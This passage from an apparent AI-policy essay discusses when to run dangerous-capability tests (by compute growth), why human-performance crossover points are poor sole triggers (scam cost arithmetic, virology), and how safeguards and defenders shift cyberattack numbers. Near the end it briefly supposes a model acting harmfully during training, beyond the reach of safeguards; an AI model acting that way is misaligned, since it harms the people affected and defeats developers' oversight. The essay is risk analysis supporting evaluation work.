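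Developers can also schedule tests by progress instead of by date. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements from later training, and Google DeepMind's first framework set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven months. If progress doubles in the sense of Anthropic's policy, effective compute grows 100-fold a year and a fourfold increase takes 3.6 months. Tests scheduled by compute therefore become more frequent as AI progress speeds up, provided that the developer can estimate its algorithmic gains.

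A testing schedule based on an average trend does not protect against a sudden jump in one ability. For the most dangerous abilities, developers would have to test the model several times during training, and more often when they change the training method.

### Objections to using people as the yardstick

Chess programs have been better than any person for decades, and nobody needs protection from them, so surpassing people is not enough to make a system dangerous. These programs can only play chess, and human weakness at chess never kept anyone safe. Astra was different because the difficulty of finding flaws in well-protected software does keep people safe. A sensible approach is to start from a possible harm, ask which human limits currently prevent it, and only then decide which crossover points to measure.

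AI can do harm long before it surpasses people. Bengio and colleagues report that people already use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail. Suppose a human scammer spends $5 on each target and deceives one in 100, while a model spends one cent and deceives one in 500. The model succeeds one-fifth as often, but each victim costs $5 instead of $500, so scams that used to lose money become profitable. A government that waited to act until AI was more persuasive than people would miss these scams.

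This rules out using human performance as the only trigger, and the companies' uplift thresholds partly reflect that. But those thresholds cover catastrophic harm, not large numbers of small frauds. For these frauds, the cost of each successful attempt would be a better measure than a comparison of skill. Human baselines still have some use, since evaluators need to know what a scam costs without AI to measure how much AI has changed that cost.

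In the virology case, by contrast, AI outscored experts before anyone had shown that it helped novices do laboratory work. A crossover point can come too late as a warning of one harm and too early as a warning of another, so developers need to choose a measure for each threat.

Risk also depends on how developers deploy a model and how well everyone else can defend themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an interest in the view that careful companies can build powerful AI safely, but this point is hard to dispute. Sarma and colleagues also advise governments to ask whether a new ability changes the balance between attackers and defenders.

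Suppose 1,000 groups attempt a serious cyberattack each year and 1% succeed, which makes 10 successful attacks. A new model would triple that number to 30 if everyone could use it freely. If safeguards block 90% of the extra attacks, there are 12. If defenders then use the same model to fix flaws and stop half of those 12, there are 6, fewer than before the model existed. The same ability could therefore increase or reduce successful attacks, depending on the safeguards and on how defenders use the model.

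But each of those reductions can fail. A thief who steals the model can remove the safeguards, and a hospital or water company may take years to fix flaws that an attacker can exploit in a day. Safeguards also do nothing about people inside the company, or about a model that acts harmfully during training. Without defenders' fixes or working safeguards, the number of attacks in the example returns to 30. A developer can use capability tests to judge how bad that case would be, and so how reliable the safeguards need to be before release.
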